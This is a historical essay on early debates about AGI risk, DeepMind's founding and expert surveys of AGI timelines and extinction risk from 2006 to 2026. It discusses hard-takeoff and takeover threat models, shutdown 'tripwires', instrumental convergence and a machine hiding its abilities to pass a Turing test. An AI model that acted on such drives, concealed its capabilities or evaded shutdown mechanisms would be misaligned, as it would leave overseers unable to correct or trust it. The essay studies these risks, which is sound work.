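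Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is about AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every pattern a computer could generate that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions that should bring it the most reward. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg used it to study what a superintelligent machine would be like. At the end of the thesis, he wrote that such a machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster and bring great prosperity.

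On Halloween 2009 he explained to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London why he doubted that anyone would be prepared in time. His last slide described what he called the Halloween Scenario. He assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a quadrillion operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms based on deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be trying to build a brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and be allowed to run their programs on supercomputers a thousand times more powerful. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that in this scenario there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

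Much of this came true. By the early 2020s several companies were openly trying to build AGI with deep neural networks, the fastest supercomputers had reached the speed Legg assumed, and nobody had a theory that could guarantee a powerful AI's goals. He did not foresee how much machines would learn from human writing, and the leading systems draw less on neuroscience than he expected. His forecast was still much better than those of most AI researchers in 2009. The neuroscientists he asked typically expected to understand the brain's reward system well before 2020.

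Two years later Legg answered emailed questions from Alexander Kruel, who interviewed experts about AI risk. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the interviews. Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. When Kruel asked how likely human extinction was if somebody developed AI badly, Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second.

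He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a machine would improve itself explosively. He thought the people who understood the first human-level AI would probably scale it up well beyond human ability themselves before it started to improve itself. After that, progress might be very fast, or it might be impossible because each gain in intelligence would need much more computing power than the last. When he gave these answers, he had been chief scientist for several months at a company that aimed to build AGI.

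### McAllester and Goertzel

McAllester, a professor in Chicago who worked on machine learning and automated reasoning, was a member of the AAAI panel but did not run an AGI project. In 2009 he told Fortnow that machines would definitely outthink people eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades. He called the self-improvement that would take them past us the "AI Chain Reaction", and later told a Pittsburgh newspaper that this would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

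John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had once told McAllester that human-level AI would arrive in between five and five hundred years. McAllester thought this was wise, and that the uncertainty was a good reason to start thinking about friendly AI. But he expected the first AGIs to be too weak to do much harm, and therefore useful for testing ways to make later ones friendly. McAllester, a leading AI researcher, was closer to Yudkowsky on the danger than to most of the panel.

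Goertzel wanted to build those first AGIs himself. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* he accepted that AGI could end the human race but denied that it probably would. He thought AGI was "near-inevitable" and that its timing depended largely on money. When AGI enthusiasts asked him whether fast progress would take something like the Manhattan Project, as they often did, he described a small full-time team that he could not afford to hire.

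### Their reasons for going on

De Garis and Goertzel argued that nobody could stop AGI. De Garis thought curiosity was in our genes, that intelligent robots would become the world's largest industry, and that neither the American nor the Chinese military could risk letting the other get ahead. Goertzel wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he did with his own career.

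De Garis's paper undermines his conclusion that artilects were inevitable, though he was right about the rivalry between the United States and China. He wrote that artilects would be built "because we will choose to do it", but reported that about half of his audiences would choose not to. He also expected the Terrans to fight a war over the question, which would be pointless if they had no chance of winning. Biologists had shown that researchers can at least pause when they halted some of their DNA experiments in the 1970s. Even if AGI is inevitable, it may matter a great deal whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060. If Legg was right that the theory of Friendly AI was running late, anyone who sped up AGI development was making the problem worse.

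Goertzel had a more urgent reason to keep building. He expected advanced AGI to cure diseases, so people would die for every year it was late. He also doubted that "unaided human minds" could cope with nanotechnology and other dangerous inventions, and hoped AGI would protect us from them. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute started from a similar premise. *Shaping the intelligence explosion* (Wood, 2009) summarises an October 2009 talk in which she compared intelligence to the lever with which Archimedes said he could move the world, because a smarter agent can find more ways to achieve its goal. A machine clever enough to cure every disease could also do enormous harm if its goal was wrong.

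The size of the stakes also counts against Goertzel. About 55 million people died in 2010. If we assume, very generously, that AGI could have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would have meant 55 million more deaths. But extinction would have killed all 6.9 billion people then alive, and one per cent of that is 69 million. So a year's delay would have saved more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, even ignoring everyone who would have been born later. Goertzel could reply that delay would not lower the risk, because humanity might destroy itself with some other technology in the meantime, and because he thought nobody would learn how to make AGI safe without building some.

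That belief was the builders' best reason for continuing, and Legg and McAllester shared it. Legg told Kruel that safety research faced "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and nobody knew how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to see how to make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions could usefully be studied in advance, but abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI.

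Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who donated to the Singularity Institute, heard a similar objection in a May 2011 phone call with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn compares the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for the comparison to hold. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they expected, and the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky said that designing safety tools so early was like trying to design Facebook before the computer existed.

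Tallinn agreed that it might be too early, but he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more. He compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing was much worse than trying something that might not work. He also thought that every kind of hard takeoff was dangerous because nobody could correct or reverse it. This is the main objection to learning by experiment, since nobody could learn from a fatal mistake. He wanted tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly. A reader of Wood's blog raised the same objection to his own view that people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, "in other words, possibly too late".

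Later experience mostly supports what Legg and Amodei said about the research. The methods companies now use to make AI systems behave came from work on systems that did not exist in 2011, and those systems learn from examples in a way that little of the Singularity Institute's early theory dealt with. In 2023 Legg told TIME that this later work had dealt with many of the difficulties people had foreseen, such as getting a machine to understand human values. He thought there was a 70% chance that he and others would know how to control AGI by 2028. Tallinn's point has not been tested, because no hard takeoff has happened.

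The builders also thought that AGI would be safer in their hands than in other people's. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to make one more likely. One was to build AGI sooner, because if careful people waited, computers would keep improving until groups with little interest in ethics could create an AGI by brute force.

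In a 2009 blog post, Legg criticised the Singularity Institute for betting everything on a single, provably correct design, which he thought meant "almost certain failure". He suggested it act more like an investor, backing several promising AGI teams and dropping those that made no progress. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety, and once a team began to get results, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. Tallinn knew of between two and five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how you counted, and said the world needed many more, "be they commercial or not".

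Almost anyone can give this reason, which weakens it. Yudkowsky had warned in his 2008 chapter that the people who cause huge catastrophes need not be evil or unusually stupid, and gave the example of the first communists, who were idealists. Adding careful teams also increases the total number of teams, and each has a reason to hurry so that a less careful one does not build AGI first. Legg saw part of this danger. He thought researchers paid too little attention to AI risk, but told Kruel that companies and governments might start an arms race if they began to panic in secret. The Singularity Institute was in a weak position to object, since it had also hoped to build a friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

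### Shared conferences, boards and donors

Many of the same people belonged to the groups that promoted AGI and the groups that warned about it. Stephen Omohundro presented his argument about the drives of AI systems at the first AGI conference, so people who were trying to build AGI were among the first to hear why it might be dangerous. While he was the Singularity Institute's director of research, Goertzel organised that conference and the next one, where some attendees answered a survey about the future of AGI.

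Despite his title, he recalled in his 2010 post that he had directed no research at the institute apart from OpenCog, his AGI project. His company, Novamente, had shared the start-up funding with the institute in 2008 and supplied some of the code, which anyone could read and change. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky and his colleagues were keeping most of their mathematical work private, partly to avoid speeding up AGI. These policies contradicted each other, and the institute did not keep both for long. The relationship faded after Michael Vassar took over the institute, which decided that OpenCog was no longer part of its work.

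Goertzel was still one of the institute's advisers when he published his attack on its central belief, and he thanked it for inviting people who disagreed with it to speak at the Singularity Summits. He also chaired Humanity+, an association of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Vassar was on its board. Nick Bostrom had co-founded the association in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association, several years before he set up the Future of Humanity Institute. Legg gave his Halloween talk to the association's British branch, and afterwards Wood asked for a volunteer to give one on Friendly AI.

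Singularity University was separate from the Singularity Institute, despite the similar name, and had a much more hopeful outlook. Kurzweil co-founded it in California in 2008 to teach entrepreneurs and executives about fast-changing technologies. He also advised the institute, and Goertzel advised both. Goertzel needed to explain in his post that the two were not affiliated, which suggests that even readers of an AGI researcher's blog confused them.

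These connections make it harder to say who believed what. Goertzel said that Bostrom, Kurzweil and Robin Hanson all knew the Scary Idea well and did not accept it. He was describing other people's opinions, and he had an interest in making the institute look isolated. But if he was right about Bostrom, the head of the best-known academic centre for AI risk agreed more with Goertzel than with Yudkowsky on this point. Yet Tallinn recalled that Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

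### DeepMind

DeepMind had the closest and most consequential ties. Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience. They founded the company in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since childhood. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis later recalled giving investors this plan: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said people were "quite confused".

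Hassabis first showed DeepMind's name in public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. He told the audience that AI researchers had been wrong to try either to write down all the rules of thought or to copy the brain's wiring. He wanted to imitate the general methods by which the brain processes information. But he had gone mainly to meet Peter Thiel, who paid for much of the conference. He had spent a year preparing, and he opened their conversation with chess because he knew Thiel loved it. He explained how good players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value, Business Insider reported, citing a *New York Times* account. Thiel invited him to come back the next day with his co-founders.

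Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a Substack article about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also reports that Yudkowsky helped connect them with Thiel.

Thiel put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of DeepMind's first £2 million, more than twice the Singularity Institute's revenue for 2010. His views help explain why he backed both organisations. He had told the 2009 Summit that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the singularity taking too long. He also liked to back ideas that other investors rejected. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, says he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was so unfashionable, and that by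 late 2012 he would not invest again because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Tallinn's fund skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The founders tried to prepare for the danger. Legg routinely told job applicants how soon AGI might come and what it might do, to see how they reacted, since "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He later led the company's technical work on AGI safety. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014. According to one of Hodson's anonymous sources, the two companies had signed an agreement that put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of an ethics board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

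DeepMind had sold itself to Google partly because Hassabis disliked spending so much time raising money. A careful team that needs a lot of money may not stay in charge of what it builds, which is a problem for anyone who argues that AGI would be safest in their own hands. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and Legg became the combined group's chief AGI scientist.

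## What surveys of experts found between 2006 and 2011

Hugo de Garis, Shane Legg and David McAllester were outspoken about when AGI would come and what it might do. The best evidence of how common such views were comes from five surveys between 2006 and 2011. Four took place at conferences and one online, and none reached a representative sample of AI researchers.

### When machines would match people

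In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that launched the field. Respondents to a poll there estimated when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". 41% chose "More than 50 years" and another 41% chose "Never", according to *AI@50 Survey* by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. The other 18% expected it by 2056. The original meeting was proposed on the conjecture that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, so the respondents who chose "Never" apparently rejected the field's founding idea.

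Luke Muehlhauser later suggested that some respondents took "every aspect" to include consciousness, so they could have answered "Never" and still expected machines to outthink people. He also thought that many respondents were probably students, whereas Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, called them a handpicked group of academic AI researchers. Nobody seems to have recorded how many people answered.

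The following year Bruce Klein, a futurist and entrepreneur, ran a one-question online survey that asked, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He received 888 answers, and about half gave dates before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind. Klein was enthusiastic about AGI and ran a website called AGI-World, so his friends probably were too.

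Ben Goertzel and his colleagues surveyed 21 people in March 2009 at AGI-09, the second AGI conference. All but four were doing AI research. The respondents included six PhD students, four faculty members, several people who led research at small organisations, and a patent attorney. Each estimated the years by which a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching various milestones. The median year for a 50% chance of passing the Turing test was 2040. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported in *How long until human-level AI?* that most respondents expected human-level AI within decades, and that all of them gave at least some chance of a milestone being reached in that time.

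The Future of Humanity Institute ran the last of the five polls at its conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. It collected 35 forms, from about 41% of attendees. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from fields including neuroscience, literature and business. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

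In *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. The years respondents gave for a 50% chance ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought human-level AI was impossible.

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a third-grade school test (AGI-09) | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
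| Passing the Turing test (AGI-09) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science (AGI-09) | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Human-level machine intelligence (Oxford, 2011) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that their respondents were somewhat more pessimistic than those at AGI-09. But they had asked about machines that can do virtually any mental work, while the AGI-09 dates covered machines that can hold a convincing conversation. The first is harder to achieve, so the same person could have given both sets of dates.

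### How the choice of respondents could explain the gap

At AI@50, 82% of respondents thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate human intelligence or would never do it. At AGI-09, most respondents expected human-level AI well within 50 years. The two surveys asked different groups of people, so their results could differ this much even if no one in the field had changed their mind between them.

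If 180 of 1,000 AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, a poll of a random sample would find that about 18% expected it, as at AI@50. But the result would be different at an AGI conference if 18 of those 180 went because they wanted to work on the problem, and only 3 of the other 820 went. A poll of everyone there would have 21 respondents, as at AGI-09, and 86% of them would expect human-level AI within 50 years. The median date at the conference would also fall within 50 years, while the median for all 1,000 researchers would not.

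I. J. Good's argument, the state of the technology and the opinions of all 1,000 researchers are the same in both polls. The example works only if believers are about 27 times as likely to attend as doubters. This is plausible for a conference about building something that doubters think is impossible.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to be too optimistic. People who already think AGI is feasible are more likely to choose to work on it, and people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. It also notes that AGI researchers have the most relevant expertise, which is a reason not to discard their answers.

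Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups answered different questions. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups the same question about when human-level AI would arrive. The median year by which respondents gave it an even chance was 2040 among attendees of the 2012 AGI conference and 2050 among leading AI researchers, most of whom had no connection with AGI. Only 29 of the 100 leading researchers they contacted replied, and those who found the subject silly were probably less likely to reply. Still, the two groups' median answers to the same question were only ten years apart, which suggests that the wording at AI@50, which included the phrase "every aspect" and the option "Never", may have mattered as much as the audience.

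Robin Hanson showed that estimates can depend heavily on the question asked. From 2012 he asked about ten AI experts how far their own specialities had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, getting all the way to human level would take 200 years, far longer than experts usually estimated when asked for a date. Hanson's question had the advantage of asking experts about work they knew well, but the calculation assumes that progress never speeds up.

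The five surveys can't easily be combined into a more reliable figure because they don't measure the same thing. Klein's respondents gave a single date, those at AI@50 chose from a list, and those at AGI-09 and in Oxford in 2011 gave dates for different levels of confidence in different events. The 2008 Oxford survey had no dates and dealt with the number of people that various disasters might kill. A simple average would also mostly repeat Klein's result, because his poll had 94% of the 944 respondents in the Klein, AGI-09 and 2011 polls combined.

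Goertzel and colleagues came close to this mistake when they wrote that their results broadly agreed with AI@50 and Klein's poll. They concluded that it was no longer a fringe belief that human-level AGI was "just around the corner". That was certainly true among the people at AGI-09, but at AI@50, the only one of the three polls held at a general AI conference, fewer than one in five respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years.

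### Estimates of the danger

The best-known early estimates of extinction risk come from an informal survey at the Future of Humanity Institute's July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19% from any cause and 5% from superintelligent AI. The median was also 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war.

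The respondents also estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least a million or at least a billion people. For a natural pandemic, the median estimates fell from 60% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion and 0.05% for extinction. For AI, they were 10%, 5% and 5%. The respondents apparently thought that an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill the rest, as you would expect from people familiar with the idea of a hard takeoff.

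These medians don't show what AI researchers thought, because they come from people who chose to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people replied or what fields they worked in, so readers can't separate out the answers of any AI researchers among them.

They also left out blank answers, though they warned that some people may have left a space empty because they thought the risk was zero. If, for example, 60 people gave a figure for AI and another 20 left the space blank to mean zero, including those 20 zeros would lower the median to the boundary of the lowest third of the 60 figures. The real effect might be large or negligible, depending on how many blanks there were and what people meant by them.

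At AGI-09 most of the respondents were AI researchers, but the question was vaguer. They estimated the chance of an outcome "negative to humanity" if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Some were more worried about the AGI itself and others about the people who would control it. One respondent expected computers to do virtually all the work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for pennies an hour within 30 years, which someone might reasonably call negative even if they expected no one to die. Even so, four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a negative outcome above 60% in all three cases.

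The January 2011 answers are more informative because each respondent divided their probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (which included existential catastrophe). Overall, respondents put more probability on the two extremes than on the outcomes in between.

That pattern could come from a split between optimists and pessimists, or from people who each expected an extreme outcome but didn't know which way it would go. If half the people put 80% on an extremely good outcome and 10% on an extremely bad one, and the other half do the reverse, the average for each extreme is 45%. The averages are the same if everyone puts 45% on each. When Sandberg and Bostrom looked at the individual answers, they found that many people had given strong weight to both extremes at once.

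This belief is consistent. If you expect machines to become far more capable than people, you will expect them to change almost everything, and if you have no idea what goals they will have, a middling result seems the least likely. People who expected human-level AI later tended to think its effects would be neutral. The correlation was strong (0.8), but the sample was very small.

It also means a survey can mislead if it only sorts experts into optimists and pessimists. A much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023 found the same mixture of optimism and concern. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

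Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics in how good or bad they expected the outcome to be. Their sample included six philosophers and eight AI researchers, so they could have detected only a very large difference.

### How the timing forecasts have held up

The Turing test is the easiest milestone to check. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had judges exchange messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the human. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young person who knew a lot about internet culture. The judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

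The median respondent at AGI-09 gave a machine a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the chance rose steadily between those years, it was about 20% by 2025. The machine that passed in 2025 was therefore earlier than the median respondent expected, but not surprisingly so.

Whether GPT-4.5 passed depends on which test the respondents had in mind. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the organisers encouraged respondents who asked to think of an hour-long test, because chatbots might find a way to game a five-minute one. Jones and Bergen's test lasted five minutes. One respondent had predicted an odd feature of the result, that a machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass. Without the instruction to play a character, GPT-4.5 convinced the judges only about a third of the time.

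AI also passed the third-grade test earlier than expected. Respondents' median estimate for a 50% chance was 2030, but chatbots were passing bar exams by 2023. Another respondent had suggested that better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade test without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. Early chatbots fit that description well, since they wrote fluent essays but made mistakes no child would make.

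Nobel-quality science is harder to judge. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but people chose the problem and designed the program to solve it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a better candidate, because the AI found the new algorithm itself. Computer science has no Nobel Prize, but a person who found that algorithm would be a contender for the field's highest awards. If it counts, the milestone came almost 20 years before the median date.

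The AGI-09 respondents' least accurate predictions were about funding. They thought $100 billion a year would bring their predicted dates for AGI forward by only a few years (a typo on some forms changed the figure to $1 billion). Several thought this much money would slow research down by attracting people who cared more about funding than ideas. They believed AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers. Much of the progress since then has instead come from training similar kinds of neural network on far more data with far more computing power, which is very expensive.

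The forecasts from AI@50 and the 2011 poll are still unresolved. Nobody can confirm "More than 50 years" until 2056, though a machine that simulated all of human intelligence before then would refute it. Anyone who answered "Never" because they thought a machine could not be conscious may prove right. But 30 years is a long time at the current rate of progress, and the 18% who expected human-level AI by 2056 look much more likely to be right than they did in 2006.

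The 2011 respondents also named milestones that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Several chose a working copy of an animal's brain, such as a rat's or a monkey's, which nobody has built. Others chose AI computer scientists that invent useful new algorithms, AI mathematicians as good as the best humans, or an AI that does AI research at a human level. AI systems have at least come close to all three. If the respondents who chose these were right, human-level AI should arrive in the early 2030s, well before the median estimate of 2050.

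Sandberg and Bostrom also asked their respondents to estimate the chance that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions at *Jeopardy!* in a match a month later. The median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won. One respondent had mistaken a practice match for the real one and believed Watson had already won.

On this evidence, the people at AGI-09 made better forecasts than most, and even they were generally too cautious. Sceptics had good reason to suspect them of wishful thinking, but knowing that a sample is biased only shows which way its answers may lean relative to the wider field's, not that the wider field is right.

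The forecasts of danger are much harder to score. The 2008 respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would kill a million people before 2100, so the fact that this hasn't happened yet is little evidence against them. They gave a 60% chance of a natural pandemic killing that many, which looks reasonable since Covid-19, assuming the virus had a natural origin. But that doesn't show their AI forecast was right.

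### Surveys of AI researchers since 2023

In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One version of their question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

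The median is the same as at the 2008 Oxford conference, but this is partly a coincidence. Grace's question had no deadline and included a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, while the 2008 question covered only deaths before 2100. The 2023 figure also came from researchers who had published at the field's main conferences, rather than from people at a conference about catastrophes, although only about 15% of the researchers approached took part.

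Nobody knows what a similar group would have said in 2009, since the AAAI panel did not give a number. AI researchers have probably become more worried since then, but these surveys can't show by how much.

People also find it hard to put a number on something so unlikely and unfamiliar. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that when respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller. The 2008 and 2023 surveys both used percentages, so their 5% medians may partly reflect people's tendency to choose small round numbers.

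The choice of respondents still makes a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard University event on the danger nearly the same question AI researchers had been asked. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a self-selected group of forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In Grace's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2047.

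In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 survey would be out soon. The 2023 figures were still the usual comparison in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the answers of 241 AI models to the same question. The models' median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' had. This agreement is weak evidence about the danger, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

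Other recent surveys give different impressions, partly because their questions differ. A team at University College London approached more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025, and Karanam answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". By contrast, MIT Sloan reported that 272 experts in another study put catastrophic risks from AI far above the levels that society usually tolerates. These results can be reconciled, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, while a safety engineer would consider that chance intolerable.

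Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar mixture of views among 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. These add up to 119%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought researchers should worry about catastrophes from less capable systems, or they may have answered without much thought.

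Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2009 the AAAI panel had been more interested in reassuring the public.

Greater concern has not always come with greater knowledge of the argument. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the modern term for Stephen Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, which he had made 17 years earlier. The experts who were least worried about AI tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Reading about these ideas may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have read more about them.

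## How being dismissed shaped the early AI safety movement

If many AI experts still did not know Omohundro's argument in 2025, hardly anyone in the field can have known it in 2008, when he had just presented it. This neglect need not explain everything unusual about the people who worried about AGI, such as their blogs about reasoning, rich donors, taste for mathematics and change of name, because people who are ignored also do things for ordinary reasons. To show that dismissal caused a decision, you need someone who gave it as a reason at the time, and some grounds for thinking they would otherwise have decided differently.

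### Teaching people to reason

The clearest admission comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Rationality* in March 2009 that many causes benefit when people think more clearly, because it takes "a little more rationality than usual" to see why they matter. He gave atheism and the legalisation of marijuana as examples, and called the Singularity Institute an unusually extreme case. Frustrated "after years of bogging down", he had set about creating rationalists.

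In 2011 he explained in more detail that he had spent a few years trying to get other people involved in AI research. He had found that it could not compete with a charity for sick kittens unless the audience already understood several ideas about decision-making. One was scope insensitivity, people's tendency to give about the same amount whether a disaster threatens thousands of lives or millions. So he went back and explained the basics. He said the institute had grown faster since then and had attracted more interesting people.

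When LessWrong opened, he banned discussion of AGI and the singularity until the end of April 2009, according to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, and some members began to write of "The Institute that Must Not be Named". He imposed the ban because Overcoming Bias had recently had too much about the singularity and not enough about rationality, according to *Seq Rerun And Say No More Of It*. His posts could reach readers who would have been put off by the argument about AGI. The blogger nameandnature (2008) recommended them "even if you consider such ideas silly".

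Yudkowsky might have written about reasoning anyway. He was planning a book on rationality by 2003, and bad reasoning was part of his theory of how the world might end. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that very few people want to destroy the world, so anyone who destroys it will probably be surprised. He returned to the theme at the 2009 Summit, where he described the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable when it has more details, although every extra detail makes it less probable. The reporter from The New Atlantis (2009) thought this was a "ridiculous" example and wrote that Yudkowsky had started by talking about "how stupid people are".

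Dismissal probably explains why Yudkowsky made teaching rationality his main work for several years, but not why the subject interested him. When he explained why he had turned to it, he talked about possible supporters and recruits who had failed to listen, rather than AI professors.

### Donors instead of universities

The professors matter more to the claim that dismissal kept the movement out of universities and made it depend on private donors. Yudkowsky thought universities were badly suited to the problem. In 2011 he said that most academics choose questions likely to produce another paper within a few months, and avoid frightening, confusing problems because the confusion would rub off on them. In Silicon Valley, by contrast, people still respected an entrepreneur whose company had failed.

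But he never had much chance of working at a university. He did not attend college, as Scientific American noted, and he and his co-founders set up the institute in 2000 to build an AI, not because a university had turned down their research proposal. There seems to be no record of a public funding body rejecting an application from them in the next ten years. Bostrom, who had a doctorate and an academic career, was able to study many of the same dangers at Oxford.

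The claim that dismissal shaped the movement is more convincing when applied to funding. Governments usually ask established researchers which projects deserve grants, and in these years most established AI researchers would have advised against funding AI safety. Rich donors didn't need their approval. Bostrom's institute also relied mostly on donations, even though it was at Oxford.

The donors may not have accepted the argument either. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that people had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil as impressive supporters, but that he had found no public statement by either man supporting the institute's specific views. After watching them speak at Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from transparency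 and strong institutions. Dismissal by experts probably kept the institute dependent on a few wealthy enthusiasts, but the institute was already outside the universities before most experts had heard of it.

### Philosophy and mathematics

By 2011 Yudkowsky was working on how a machine could rewrite its own program without losing its goals. One of his main difficulties came from Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

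Suppose a machine will switch to a new version of its program only if it can prove that the switch is safe, and the new version will act only on what it can prove. To approve the switch, the old version has to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same rules of proof, the old version has to prove that its own rules lead only to true statements. Löb's theorem says that if a system of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove that 1 equals 2. So a system without contradictions cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and the machine could approve only successors with weaker rules than its own.

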